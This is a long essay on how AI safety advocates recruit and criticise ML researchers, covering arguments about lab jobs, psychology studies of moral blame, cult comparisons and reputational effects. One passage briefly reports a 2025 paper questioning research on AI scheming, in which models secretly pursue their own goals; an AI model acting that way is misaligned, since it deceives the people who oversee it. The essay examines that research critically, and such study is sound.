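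Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even the safety jobs do harm, because they help companies make products people will buy and make it easier to recruit idealistic researchers for capabilities work. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that some of its readers might do best in non-safety roles. Ellen complained, with good reason, that the 80,000 Hours job board sent people straight to the companies' application pages, so many would never read its warnings.

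Carlsmith accepts an unusual amount of the case against his employer, Anthropic. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no developer has an adequate safety plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway, to help design the character of its model Claude, because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere. He believes the company probably does more good than harm, but doesn't think his decision to join depends on this, since someone can do good work at a harmful institution.

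One reader said Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Elmore criticised him publicly, as she recalls in a post about a FOOM Magazine interview. But the essay shows that someone can accept the premises about risk and knowledge and still dispute the conclusion about blame. It is least convincing on whether doing good is enough to make such a job permissible, where Carlsmith relies mostly on his intuition that certain safety researchers he knows are right to work there.

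After Coxon's resignation, people on LessWrong debated whether other employees should follow him. *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* proposed that employees stay, refuse harmful tasks and leave the company to decide whether to fire them. Some readers liked this idea, and one said he had joined OpenAI already committed to avoiding capabilities work. Others expected companies to sideline such people quietly. One reader doubted that even insiders could tell which tasks were harmful, and another thought almost all the work at OpenAI and Anthropic was harmful. If people this familiar with the companies can't agree on which tasks to refuse, an academic can hardly be expected to know which research is harmless.

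### What this means for academic machine learning

The argument is much weaker against most academic researchers. Someone who makes tumour detection more reliable, or proves a theorem about small neural networks, probably does almost nothing to bring dangerous AI closer. 80,000 Hours even mentions medical AI as an alternative to working at a frontier company.

Some academics have more reason to consider this argument. A method that makes training much cheaper could spread quickly to frontier AI companies, and cheaper models cost less to misuse. Professors also train the people these companies hire, which the calculation above leaves out. A researcher in this position could sensibly ask who is likely to use a result and whether some details should stay private. They might still publish, because the same method could let universities and safety researchers study models they couldn't otherwise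 afford.

To blame a particular academic, a critic would need to know what the research was, how it might contribute to a catastrophe, and whether the researcher could have foreseen that. People don't always check before criticising. The writer who pleaded with EA members not to criticise safety staff also described being berated at a party for saying that they "work on AI", and having to explain that they did nothing cutting-edge.

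## How researchers respond to being told their work is harmful

An ML researcher who is told that their work endangers people hears both a claim about AI and a judgement of themselves. In a forum comment, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes imagined what happens when the judgement comes first. In his example, a "doomer", someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, walks up to a capabilities researcher, curses them for hastening the apocalypse and tells them to join in opposing knowledge and progress. The researcher curses back and tells the doomer to go away.

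Byrnes thought such an exchange would be worse than useless, because the next time someone raised the subject, the researcher could say they had already heard the argument and it was stupid, even if the new version was much better. He wanted people to see capabilities researchers as future allies and win them over gently, though he thought people could be blunter with someone who already believed in the danger.

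A LessWrong commenter worried about organised persuasion for a similar reason. If the people who approach researchers mostly repeat an ideology, the commenter argued, researchers will correctly conclude that those people are engaged in a power struggle and have no coherent view of their own. Researchers will then see even sincere arguments as attempts to win that struggle.

Byrnes invented his example, but a former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab described a milder reaction from experience. Even mentioning the dangers of advanced AI over lunch was a faux pas there. Colleagues found the subject distracting and associated it with a group they looked down on. They also found it rude, because it implied that something was wrong with work they all cared about.

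### The psychology of expected blame

Psychologists have studied this reaction, though not in AI researchers. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports the best-known experiments. Participants played detective and chose the likeliest of three burglary suspects. The descriptions pointed to the only Black suspect, so nearly everyone picked him. Participants then saw a form supposedly filled in by someone else, who had either made the same choice or refused to choose because they considered the task racist. People who had accused the Black suspect tended to dislike the person who refused, while people who had only watched did not.

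In one version of the experiment, with 117 men, the accusers rated the refuser about 0.6 standard deviations below someone who had gone along with the task. They disliked him largely because they expected him to dislike them. In another version, the hostility disappeared when participants first wrote about a quality they valued in themselves, perhaps because this left them with less need to defend their self-image.

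The evidence for these results is weaker than their fame suggests. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper's statistics, notes that the key difference in the first detective experiment was not statistically significant and that several other results barely were. A large replication project repeated the last experiment online in 2015 with 75 people, in groups of 20, 28 and 27 according to Reinhart's *Resenting moral rebels* (2017). Participants again liked the refuser less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), and the project recorded a failed replication. Monin objected that nobody had consulted him and that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay in the laboratory with a short online question. *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a second failure,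 published in 2023.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students saw little moral difference between vegetarians and other people (about a third of a point on a seven-point scale), but they expected vegetarians to see a gap nine times as large. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative their words were (correlation −0.52).

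To find out whether expected blame caused the hostility, Minson and Monin then gave 255 meat-eaters the same questions in different orders. Those who first thought about how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians slightly worse, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher was worse. But they defended meat-eating slightly less, though this difference was only marginally significant. Minson and Monin suggested that people who had already put vegetarians down had less need to defend their diet. If the same is true of AI researchers, one who is rude about a recruiter could still be considering the recruiter's argument.

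Word choice alone can make people expect blame. In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont surveyed 1,409 British adults about people who call an animal "someone" instead of "something". Meat-eaters were less keen to get to know such a person. Vegans were keener, but even they thought the wording sounded arrogant.

Applying these findings to ML takes care, because a meat-eater knows that an animal died, whereas an ML researcher may sincerely believe that their work endangers nobody. The closest counterpart to the person who refused the detective task is probably a colleague who resigns on principle. The theory predicts that those who stay will resent the one who leaves, yet two of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his criticism when he resigned. This is only one case, but it counts against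 assuming that insiders always resent their critics.

### Five ways to answer an accusation

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five "techniques of neutralization" to explain how young delinquents could break rules they mostly accepted. Delinquents could deny responsibility, deny that anyone was harmed, deny that there was a real victim, attack their critics, or claim a higher loyalty. People in AI have publicly said things that resemble each of these, though few of them were answering the charge that their own research might cause a catastrophe.

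Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to denying responsibility in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Defending the company's conduct in general, he rejected the claim that nobody could be ethical and work at Meta, saying that people there were trying to do the right thing but made mistakes and could not always predict side effects. In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a version more specific to advanced AI to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Sun had held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier AI companies and found that one of their motives was techno-determinism, the belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, which applies the replaceability argument to a whole industry.

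The clearest denial of injury came from Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel. In June 2022 he released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a message board full of racist and other hateful posts, after using it to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages there. The Gradient (2022) reported that when other researchers objected, he asked for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm, or a likely one that existing models could not also cause. It compared this to giving away a malware toolkit and calling it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet shown any damage. The reply would be even weaker against warnings about human extinction, because a concrete instance would come too late, though this also makes it hard for critics to prove their case.

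Kilcher also came close to denying that he had harmed anyone. He told The Verge that people on the board fully expected bots and foul language, and that his bots had done little more than puzzle them.

For advanced AI, the nearest example of this is a remark Sun heard at a workshop. Everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans, but one man was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more. On that view, people who lose control of the world have not lost anything they were entitled to. Sun said a few influential people in AI held such views but did not think they were common at the companies. There is better evidence for this kind of reasoning about food. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replicated two studies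 which suggested that people who care about animals but eat them resolve the tension partly by denying that those animals have much of a mind.

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor whose work on machine translation helped lead to the Transformer, criticised the people giving the warnings. When VentureBeat asked him in 2023 about the effective altruist money behind the public statement on extinction risk, he said too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex" and wanted to rescue everyone from a doom that only they could see. LeCun had likened fears of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult". By 2026, according to Sun, "doomer" had become one of the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley, implying that a person would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thought the insult discouraged young people from careers in safety, though it seemed to affect technical safety research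 less.

Cho's interview also includes something like an appeal to a higher duty. He was spending half his time at the biotechnology company Genentech, designing antibodies and drugs, and said he tried to show his students work with small but tangible benefits. Developing medicines is a considerably better justification than loyalty to friends or a gang, which is what usually motivated Sykes and Matza's delinquents.

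Some of what Sun heard doesn't fit the scheme, because many researchers at frontier companies did not deny that harm was coming. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea and expected few jobs to be left. Some were building AI partly to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed, which explains why they do the work but doesn't excuse it. The need to protect one's self-image seems to explain these researchers less well than it explains people who insist that AI is harmless.

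### When a reply is simply a disagreement

Sorting researchers' replies into Sykes and Matza's categories is easy but rather unfair, because Sykes and Matza were writing about young people who had broken the law. A boy who smashes a window and says that nobody got hurt is making an excuse, but an engineer who says the same about a well-built bridge is telling the truth. Calling a researcher's reply "defensive" assumes that the researcher has done something that needs defending, which is the point in dispute. It also gives the accuser a reason not to answer the reply.

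LeCun's remark about a cult is a brief part of an interview in which he mostly argues about engineering. He said that people who fear a sudden takeover imagine engineers building a superintelligent system and switching it on untested. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet and immediately filling it with a thousand passengers. Airliners became safe through decades of refinement, and he expected the same of AI. He proposed building systems with hard-wired objectives they could not violate, and thought that designing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and attributed that desire to the evolution of social species.

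These arguments have weaknesses. TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died while the industry was learning to make flying safe, and nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. LeCun also expected large language models to reach a dead end soon, and progress since 2023 has counted against that prediction. But other people can check these claims about machines, and a researcher can be wrong about AI without being defensive.

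Cho's main complaint was about priorities. He had read the transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and found no proposals for dealing with the harms AI was already causing or for making the most of its benefits. He respected Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers who had warned about extinction, and had studied under Bengio. But he thought anyone's estimate of such risks involved subjective judgement, and he avoided telling people his own because he knew his authority was "not well-calibrated". He doesn't sound stung by an accusation. VentureBeat had not accused him of anything, and VentureBeat, not Cho, had brought up effective altruism.

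Researchers also disagree with the case for AI risk when the person presenting it is friendly. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates released 11 conversations with researchers who had agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes and were paid. Gates compared the work to therapy because the relationship between the two people affects how open the listener is, whatever the quality of the arguments. Established researchers also had more settled views than students, so changing their minds took a real dialogue. In Gates's larger set of interviews, most people had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead, so they could hardly have spent years suppressing guilt about the danger. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited responded, and that those who did were probably friendlier and more sociable than most.

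Byrnes, on the other side of the debate, similarly acknowledged that some reasonable people had understood and engaged with all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

### A test that removes the blame

One way to test whether a researcher's reply is defensive is to make the same argument without the blame and see whether the reply changes. If the researcher still objects that the scenario is implausible, the objection is probably about AI. Blame has probably influenced the objection if it appears only when the researcher feels blamed.

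Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar (2021) ran this test on meat-eaters in *The cost of attributing moral blame*, giving Israeli volunteers a flyer about the suffering of farm animals. The facts were the same in every version, but the title and opening sentences differed. One version was titled "Eating meat is a violent act" and suggested that readers knew what they were supporting. Another raised the question of what the meat industry had to hide, which put the blame on companies for concealing the facts. Two of the three experiments also included a neutral version.

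| Experiment | Meat-eaters tested | Willingness to eat less meat after the blaming flyer (1–10) | After the flyer that blamed the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 3.77 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 689 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 3 | 316 | 3.87 | 4.67 |

In the third experiment the neutral flyer scored 4.45, much closer to the version that blamed the industry, so blaming readers seems to have hurt the flyer more than absolving them helped it. Participants remembered the facts equally well with every version. But those who felt blamed were more likely to say that veganism was not a moral question, and in the third experiment they also felt less able to change their diet. They also reported more reactance (anger at being told what to do), which is another possible explanation for the result.

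Across all three experiments, the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The second experiment found no effect, but its participants did not see the blaming flyer as more blaming than the other flyer, so it was a poor test of the idea. All three measured what people said they would do, not what they later ate.

Nobody appears to have tested how ML researchers respond to the same argument with and without blame. Field's reading experiment comes closest, but it compared different passages. The respondents' complaints about evidence sound more like disagreement than hurt feelings, but the experiment was not designed to tell these apart.

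A proper test could give researchers the same technical case for AI risk with two different openings. One would be a claim that people who do capabilities research are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, and the other would be a description of competition between companies. The researchers would then write down their objections and rate each step of the argument.

The practical obstacle to an experiment is recruiting enough researchers. If the effect were as small as it was for meat-eaters, each group would need about 390 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting it. At a 5% response rate, that would mean sending more than 15,000 invitations.

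People can respond defensively to a false charge, so if blame made researchers more hostile, that would not show that the accusation was sound. Blame also adds the claims that the researcher knew of the danger and had an acceptable alternative. Someone may reasonably reject those claims and accept the rest of the argument, so a comparison of the versions with and without blame should cover only the steps they share.

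### When the field did accept moral censure

ML researchers sometimes condemn research on moral grounds. In June 2022, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a public statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Bengio, dozens of other professors, and senior researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as to detect it, but held that deploying the bot on unsuspecting people met no reasonable standard.

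Hugging Face, which hosted the model, had already restricted and then blocked access to it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment of having the model post on the message board "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to Fortune (2022).

Some people thought the critics were the problem. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* suggested that a letter against Yannic Kilcher, an independent researcher, was "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". On Twitter, one of Kilcher's defenders hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the first researchers to object, received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

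The letter concerned a specific act by a named person, and anyone could read the model's posts. It also appealed to standards that most researchers already held about hate speech and experiments on people. Above all, the signatories were judging someone else. They were in a similar position to the people in the detective experiments who had only watched, and who did not turn against the person who refused. To accept the accusation against capabilities research, they would have to condemn work that they, their students or their employers do.

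The researcher who described lunch at the AI lab was more pessimistic, concluding from the letter that most people in ML take responsibility for moral problems their community already cares about, and that good arguments do little to change which problems those are.

Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction risk, is an exception. In its interview with Cho a year after the letter, VentureBeat noted that Bengio now felt "lost" and somewhat regretful about his life's work.

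## What the comparison with cults and religion gets right and wrong

People who dislike AI safety recruiting often compare it with religion, but they mean different things. LeCun was criticising people's beliefs when he spoke of an "apocalyptic cult". Hobbhahn was thinking of how recruiters behave when he mentioned Jehovah's Witnesses, and so was Hawking when his local EA group reminded him of student religious societies. Other critics mean a community that takes over its members' lives. Each comparison needs its own evidence, because a group can expect the world to end without trying to recruit anyone, or recruit pushily for a sensible cause.

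### Believing that the world may end

The most detailed comparison of beliefs is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserted AI equivalents in brackets. The upheaval was the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that might change its course were AI bans and airstrikes on data centres. In the purified world that followed, believers would at least be acknowledged to have been right. Andreessen was surprised that more people didn't see the pattern.

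Some ML researchers have made the comparison more briefly. François Chollet, then at Google, had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expected it to bring a life of abundance. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he called both groups "eschatological cults", meaning cults concerned with the end of the world. In the same article, LeCun complained that predictions of doom make people give up instead of looking for solutions, and that a small number of radicals with "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" had too much influence over regulators.

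Chollet was right to include the optimists. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular writers on robotics and AI had borrowed themes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as leaving a flawed world for a perfect one in a new kind of body. He mainly discussed people like Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who looked forward to uploading human minds into machines. Andreessen's essay also fits part of the definition he quoted. It promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" and calls developing AI a moral obligation.

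Like members of millenarian groups, many people worried about AI expect a transformation within their lifetimes and think a fairly small number of people could affect how it goes. But they expect something different for themselves. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a group whose members believed they would soon rule a restored earth, and who told possible recruits that early converts would be "in on the ground floor of something big". People who join an AI safety group get no such promise, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too.

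The group's doctrine also explained everything from the weather to the latest national disaster as the work of spirits, so almost nothing could count against it. Andreessen raised a similar objection to AI risk, asking what would falsify it. He has a point about the claim as a whole, since nobody could observe human extinction and report it. But researchers can test some of the smaller claims it depends on, such as whether trained models pick up goals their developers did not intend.

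### Recruiting as missionary work

Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of the word "mechanistic", told Transformer that academics had regarded people worried about existential risk with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A person can feel that suspicion even towards a missionary whose religion is true, because the missionary's friendliness comes with a hope that the listener will change their life. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that AI safety is a cult or that its arguments are bad. Saphra was summing up a mood among her colleagues, and nobody has measured how many of them shared it.

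Sociologists have studied how people convert to small religious movements, so we can compare AI safety recruiting with that process. Lofland and Stark studied an early American branch of what became known as the Unification Church. The branch's members expected God to restore the world to the Garden of Eden by 1967, and by mid-1963 it had 21 converts on the West Coast. Lofland and Stark proposed that a person converted only when seven conditions were all met.

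| Condition | Example from the group |
|---|---|
| Acute, lasting tension | A man who dreamed of being an inventor had left two colleges after a semester each |
| A habit of seeing problems in religious terms | Converts knew little about psychiatric or political explanations of their troubles |
| Thinking of oneself as a religious seeker | One man went to a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening |
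| A turning point in life | A graduate student had just failed his doctoral qualifying exams |
| An emotional bond with a member | Early converts included two neighbours, a husband and his workmate |
| Weak or absent ties to outsiders | A man told his mother in Germany only months after he had accepted the faith |
| Intensive contact with members | After 11 months of pressure, a lukewarm believer moved into a shared house and was fully committed within two months |

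Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the converts, and all 15 fitted their model. They thought the first six conditions were enough to make someone profess the belief, and that intensive contact then turned that person into a "deployable agent" who would devote their life to the cause.

A campus AI safety group easily meets some of these conditions. Students are often near a turning point, and the 1960s converts included two college seniors with only vague plans. Friendship matters too, as it did for Kaufman at Harvard. Retreats provide several days of intensive contact, and Kairos uses its residential workshops to turn interest into commitment, much as the theory would suggest. People also learn most jobs by spending a lot of time with practitioners, so the resemblance doesn't show that the workshops are manipulative.

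The religious conditions fit badly, at least if taken literally. Hawking's imaginary student Bob, who wants someone to tell him what to do, is a kind of secular seeker. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Is EA a cult?* recalled a survey in which 86% of EA members were not religious, and thought this made it easier for EA to serve as a religion in their lives. But Bob is not much like an ML professor who has spent twenty years on computer vision and wasn't looking for a new purpose.

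Ties to outsiders are probably the biggest difference. The group nearly converted a newly married student who thought its message was probably true, but his wife never accepted it and he left to stay with her. Most students come home from an AI safety retreat to friends, classes and relatives who have heard nothing about it. Established researchers also have colleagues who may find the subject embarrassing. Lofland and Stark's theory implies that such people are hard to convert, which fits Hobbhahn's experience with professors. A conference poster or a 37-minute call with Arkose also offers little chance to form a bond with anyone.

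The group was also less honest. Its members recruited mainly by going to other people's religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers, whereas campus AI safety groups usually advertise what they are. The closest parallel in the accounts from ML is Gates's interview invitation, which left out AI safety, but Gates was conducting a real study.

### How well the theory has held up

Fifteen converts to one movement are a small basis for a general theory. In 1966 Lofland suggested that the model applied universally, but he later maintained that he had never meant it for wider use, as Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry.

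*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the model against evidence from Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper. Members recalled an average of three personal problems from before they joined, and 69% mentioned a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. This is weak evidence that tension leads to conversion, because problems were also common in the general population. In a 1957 survey of American adults, about 41% reported marital problems and 75% trouble raising their children. Snow and Phillips also warned that converts reinterpret their pasts in light of their new beliefs, so someone who has found a purpose may remember having lacked one.

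They found little support for the model as a whole, but two of its conditions, emotional bonds and intensive contact with members, did seem essential. Rudy (1984) came to the same conclusion after comparing ten case studies of diverse groups.

AI safety groups meet both of these conditions, but so do choirs and start-ups, so this helps the critics' case less than it might seem to. The research supports the narrower claim that people often adopt a group's beliefs partly because they like its members. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". This probably describes some AI safety recruits, but others, such as Hobbhahn, first came across the ideas in a book.

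### How few workshop guests joined

Comparing recruiters to a cult can also suggest that they have unusual power over people. In the 1970s many British parents believed this of the Unification Church, whose members had a reputation for brainwashing recruits. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls testing this idea by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. On these figures, fewer than 50 of every 1,000 guests would still have been members after two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

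Barker's figures show that a religious movement with a reputation for mind control kept few of its guests, so a weekend retreat about AI is unlikely to overpower anyone's judgement. Banerjee, the Columbia organiser, later had a change of heart, which shows that a retreat can be persuasive and that the effect can wear off. But a low success rate doesn't excuse the recruiters, since people can reasonably object to pressure even when it fails.

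Her work also gives a reason not to judge recruitment by how visible it is. Barker (2018) explains in *The Unification Church* that the movement's Western membership was much smaller than either its leaders or its opponents claimed, and that it seemed larger partly because members spent long hours approaching people in public. Students in British Columbia once told her there were hundreds of members in the province, but after searching for a couple of days she found that there were only four. A few eager organisers on a campus could give a similarly misleading impression.

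### The community as a high-control group

*Is EA a cult?*, a post by nadavb, described EA as a suspicious outsider might see it. In this view, members spend heavily on converting the young, hand out their gurus' books, and consult the movement's doctrine about their jobs and donations. Many live with other members, and some want romantic partners from the group. They think normal people are blind to an approaching catastrophe that they themselves have a special role in preventing. nadavb didn't believe EA was a cult in the extreme sense, but thought that people who got this impression weren't crazy.

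Several readers welcomed the post, while others wanted better evidence. One argued that seeming "cultish" is a poor proxy for being bad. Advertising EA too aggressively is probably a mistake, this reader said, but not because cults also advertise. Another, who worked on outreach to high-school students, pointed out that the post promised to show harm beyond a bad impression but didn't. The author agreed, said the whole post was based on intuition and anecdote, and listed some harms that seemed likely, including groupthink and too little engagement with outsiders.

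There is better evidence of harm in a few groups on the edge of the rationalist community. For a report published by the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, spoke to ten people associated with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of them well, which encouraged frankness but made the reporting less detached. Three groups feature most:

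- **The Zizians**, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have links to six violent deaths. Brennan attributes the violence mainly to their unusual version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, which led them to believe they should always escalate when threatened.
- **Leverage Research** was an organisation whose staff lived together and analysed one another's minds, sometimes in sessions that lasted for hours. Some came to believe in demons, and rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals.
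- **Black Lotus** was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives, and one former member said this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the coerced drug-taking.

Fear of AI contributed to some of this. Brennan describes people who believed humanity was close to extinction but lacked the skills or mental health to work on the problem. They attached themselves to any project that seemed likely to help, and the unlucky ones ended up in a group like these. Campus recruiters could add to this problem, because they can alarm far more students than the field can employ. By 2025, according to Transformer, the MATS training programme was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. A professor who becomes worried about AI can at least start a new project in their current job.

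Believing in the danger doesn't usually have such results. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, a group house meant to attract talented young rationalists. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to drive and to program, and got a job. Brennan found that groups with practical goals like his tended to stay healthy, while the ones that went wrong spent their days discussing one another's psychology.

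None of this is evidence about student societies or conference outreach. Brennan interviewed people connected to particular groups, several of which were troubled, so their accounts can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Members of the harmful groups were often mentally ill, estranged from their families or struggling to pay rent, so their experiences are a poor guide to how a salaried ML researcher would fare.

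Brennan's later essay, *The structure of ideological abuse*, offers a way to assess more ordinary groups. Drawing on a book by Dysmas de Lassus about abuse in Catholic religious communities, Brennan traces the problem to a community's control over its members' beliefs, preferences and conscience. Warning signs include secret teachings, the loss of one's friends on leaving, and a ban on disagreement about how to achieve the group's purpose. Brennan says members should be free to argue about questions such as whether to work for a frontier AI company.

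AI safety does well on that point, since its members argue about those jobs constantly and in public, and anyone can read the main arguments online. Leaving is much harder for some people than for others. Banerjee resigned, published his criticisms and got a civil reply from CEA. But Transformer reports that some researchers in EA and rationalist circles live, date and spend their time online only with other members of the community. They could lose a job, a home and most of their friends at once by leaving, whereas an academic who ignores a recruiter's email risks none of these.

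### What the label does to a listener

Calling a group a cult shifts attention from what its members claim to what sort of people they are. Once a listener accepts the label, a speaker's conviction looks like fanaticism and their command of the arguments looks like indoctrination. Andreessen gives reasons to discount almost everyone whose alarm could count as evidence. He says that AI developers who warn about their own work are claiming credit for its importance, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that the cult has drawn in some other experts.

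Calling people who worry about AI a cult doesn't help settle whether AI is dangerous, but Andreessen also made an argument about the danger itself. He said AI is mathematics and code, without the drives that evolution gave living things, and so will not come to want to kill anyone. An investor with no expertise in AI replied in *Why AI may not save the world* that nobody understands language models well enough to rule out their developing goals. The investor also noted that people with opposite views on life and ethics agree about the danger, which would be odd for a cult.

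The writer Alan Jacobs said much the same in his margin notes on Andreessen's essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he had no stake in defending the supposed cult, but he still complained that Andreessen had promised to consider the arguments on their merits and then called people names.

Calling a group a cult can make it more isolated. Brennan writes that people from Leverage Research had to justify or apologise for their organisation at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people who might have talked them out of its stranger ideas. Barker saw much worse in Britain, where some parents hired people to kidnap adult children they believed had been brainwashed. The children often returned to their movements more fanatical, although most would probably have left on their own. When Barker said on the radio that the Unification Church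 had fewer than 150 members in the country, indignant listeners contacted the station. Opponents accused her of being a cult apologist, or even a member.

People may call EA a cult partly because its concerns are unfamiliar. One reader of *Is EA a cult?* wondered whether people say this about EA, but not about environmentalism, mainly because EA's concerns are less mainstream.

### Why the resemblance can still matter

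People in AI safety can reply that none of these resemblances affects whether AI is dangerous. Astronomers who calculated that an asteroid would probably hit the Earth in twenty years would also expect a catastrophe, call for drastic action and believe that a small, dedicated group might prevent it. Their calculation could be correct even though they fit much of Andreessen's definition.

Astronomers could publish the orbit, though, and observatories around the world could check it. The case for AI risk is harder to check. Someone who can't assess every step has to decide how far to trust the people making the argument, which depends partly on how those people came to believe it. If they were persuaded partly by their friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

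A standard formula estimates how much correlated errors weaken the evidence from agreement. If the errors in *n* people's judgements have an average correlation of *r*, their combined opinion is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 100 people, that is about nine independent opinions at a correlation of 0.1 and about three at 0.3. Nobody has measured the correlation in AI safety, but it is unlikely to be zero because many people in the field took the same introductory course and went to the same retreats.

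Some researchers who take AI risk seriously have raised this concern themselves. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compared research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with studies of language in apes fifty years earlier. Researchers in those earlier studies had been too ready to see what they hoped for. The paper noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from a close-knit community had written most of the papers on scheming, and that researchers who worry about AI risk might read too much into a model's behaviour. It called for more rigorous studies. Those would help outsiders far more than deciding whether the community is a cult.

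Sceptics influence one another too. An academic who learned from colleagues that AI risk was a fringe concern may never have examined the arguments either. Outsiders should probably give extra weight to people who became worried after long careers elsewhere in ML, such as Hinton and Bengio, and to surveys that reach well beyond the safety community. The median ML researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe is lower than many insiders' estimates, but it is hard to attribute to recruitment events such as weekend retreats.

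Brennan credits rationalists with taking both COVID-19 and the dangers of AI seriously before most people did, and observes that their clearest successes have been about events in the outside world rather than human nature. If that is right, an ML researcher has more reason to trust them about AI than about how their recruiting comes across.

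## How a bad impression outlasts the contact that caused it

Someone who finds a recruiter pushy may spend less than an hour with them but can mention the encounter to colleagues for years. Some of those colleagues will later decide whether to answer an email about AI safety or supervise a student who wants to work on it. The best descriptions of how this happens come from university EA groups. There is some evidence about what ML researchers thought after a conversation and about AI safety's standing among academics, but nobody has traced a story from one researcher to the next.

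### From one conversation to a reputation

Organisers rarely learn why people leave, and Hawking argued in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* that they are less likely to hear some reasons than others. A student who has a clash with football practice will say so, but one who finds the organisers too zealous will probably keep quiet. Even organisers who ask for feedback will therefore hear that complaint less often than students have it.

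The student may be more open with friends. Hawking wrote that if a talk goes so badly that a listener starts telling altruistic friends that EA is a thinly veiled cult, the organisers will almost never find out. They won't notice that the friends stay away either, because they never expected them to come.

One of Hawking's friends had this second-hand view of EA. He worked on Bayesian inference, a branch of statistics close to ML, had an offer from a trading firm, and hoped to give some of his income to charity, so EA groups would have been delighted to meet him. But he openly called EA a cult and didn't want to follow its recommendations, although as far as Hawking knew he had never been to an EA event. Hawking had heard other mathematicians at his university say the same, usually when asked about EA.

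An organiser who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 replied with a similar story from a freshers' fair, where student societies recruit. Volunteers at a stall just beyond the EA one overheard about ten groups of three call EA a cult. That was 1 to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who had passed, though the volunteers can't have heard every conversation. Another reader hesitated to conclude much from "a few sarcastic teenagers" and would rather have heard from thoughtful people who had taken part and left. The organiser answered that many of the students seemed to have come across EA before, and that more conscientious students would hear such remarks even if they didn't make them.

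The organiser also compared the spread of such stories to an epidemic, in which R is the average number of people each case infects. When few people had heard of EA, someone with a bad story about it knew hardly anyone who would care, so R was below 1 and the story died out. As the movement grew, more students had encountered it or knew someone who had, and the organiser thought R was now close to 1 or above it. If so, a growing movement could get a worse reputation even if its recruiters behaved no worse than before.

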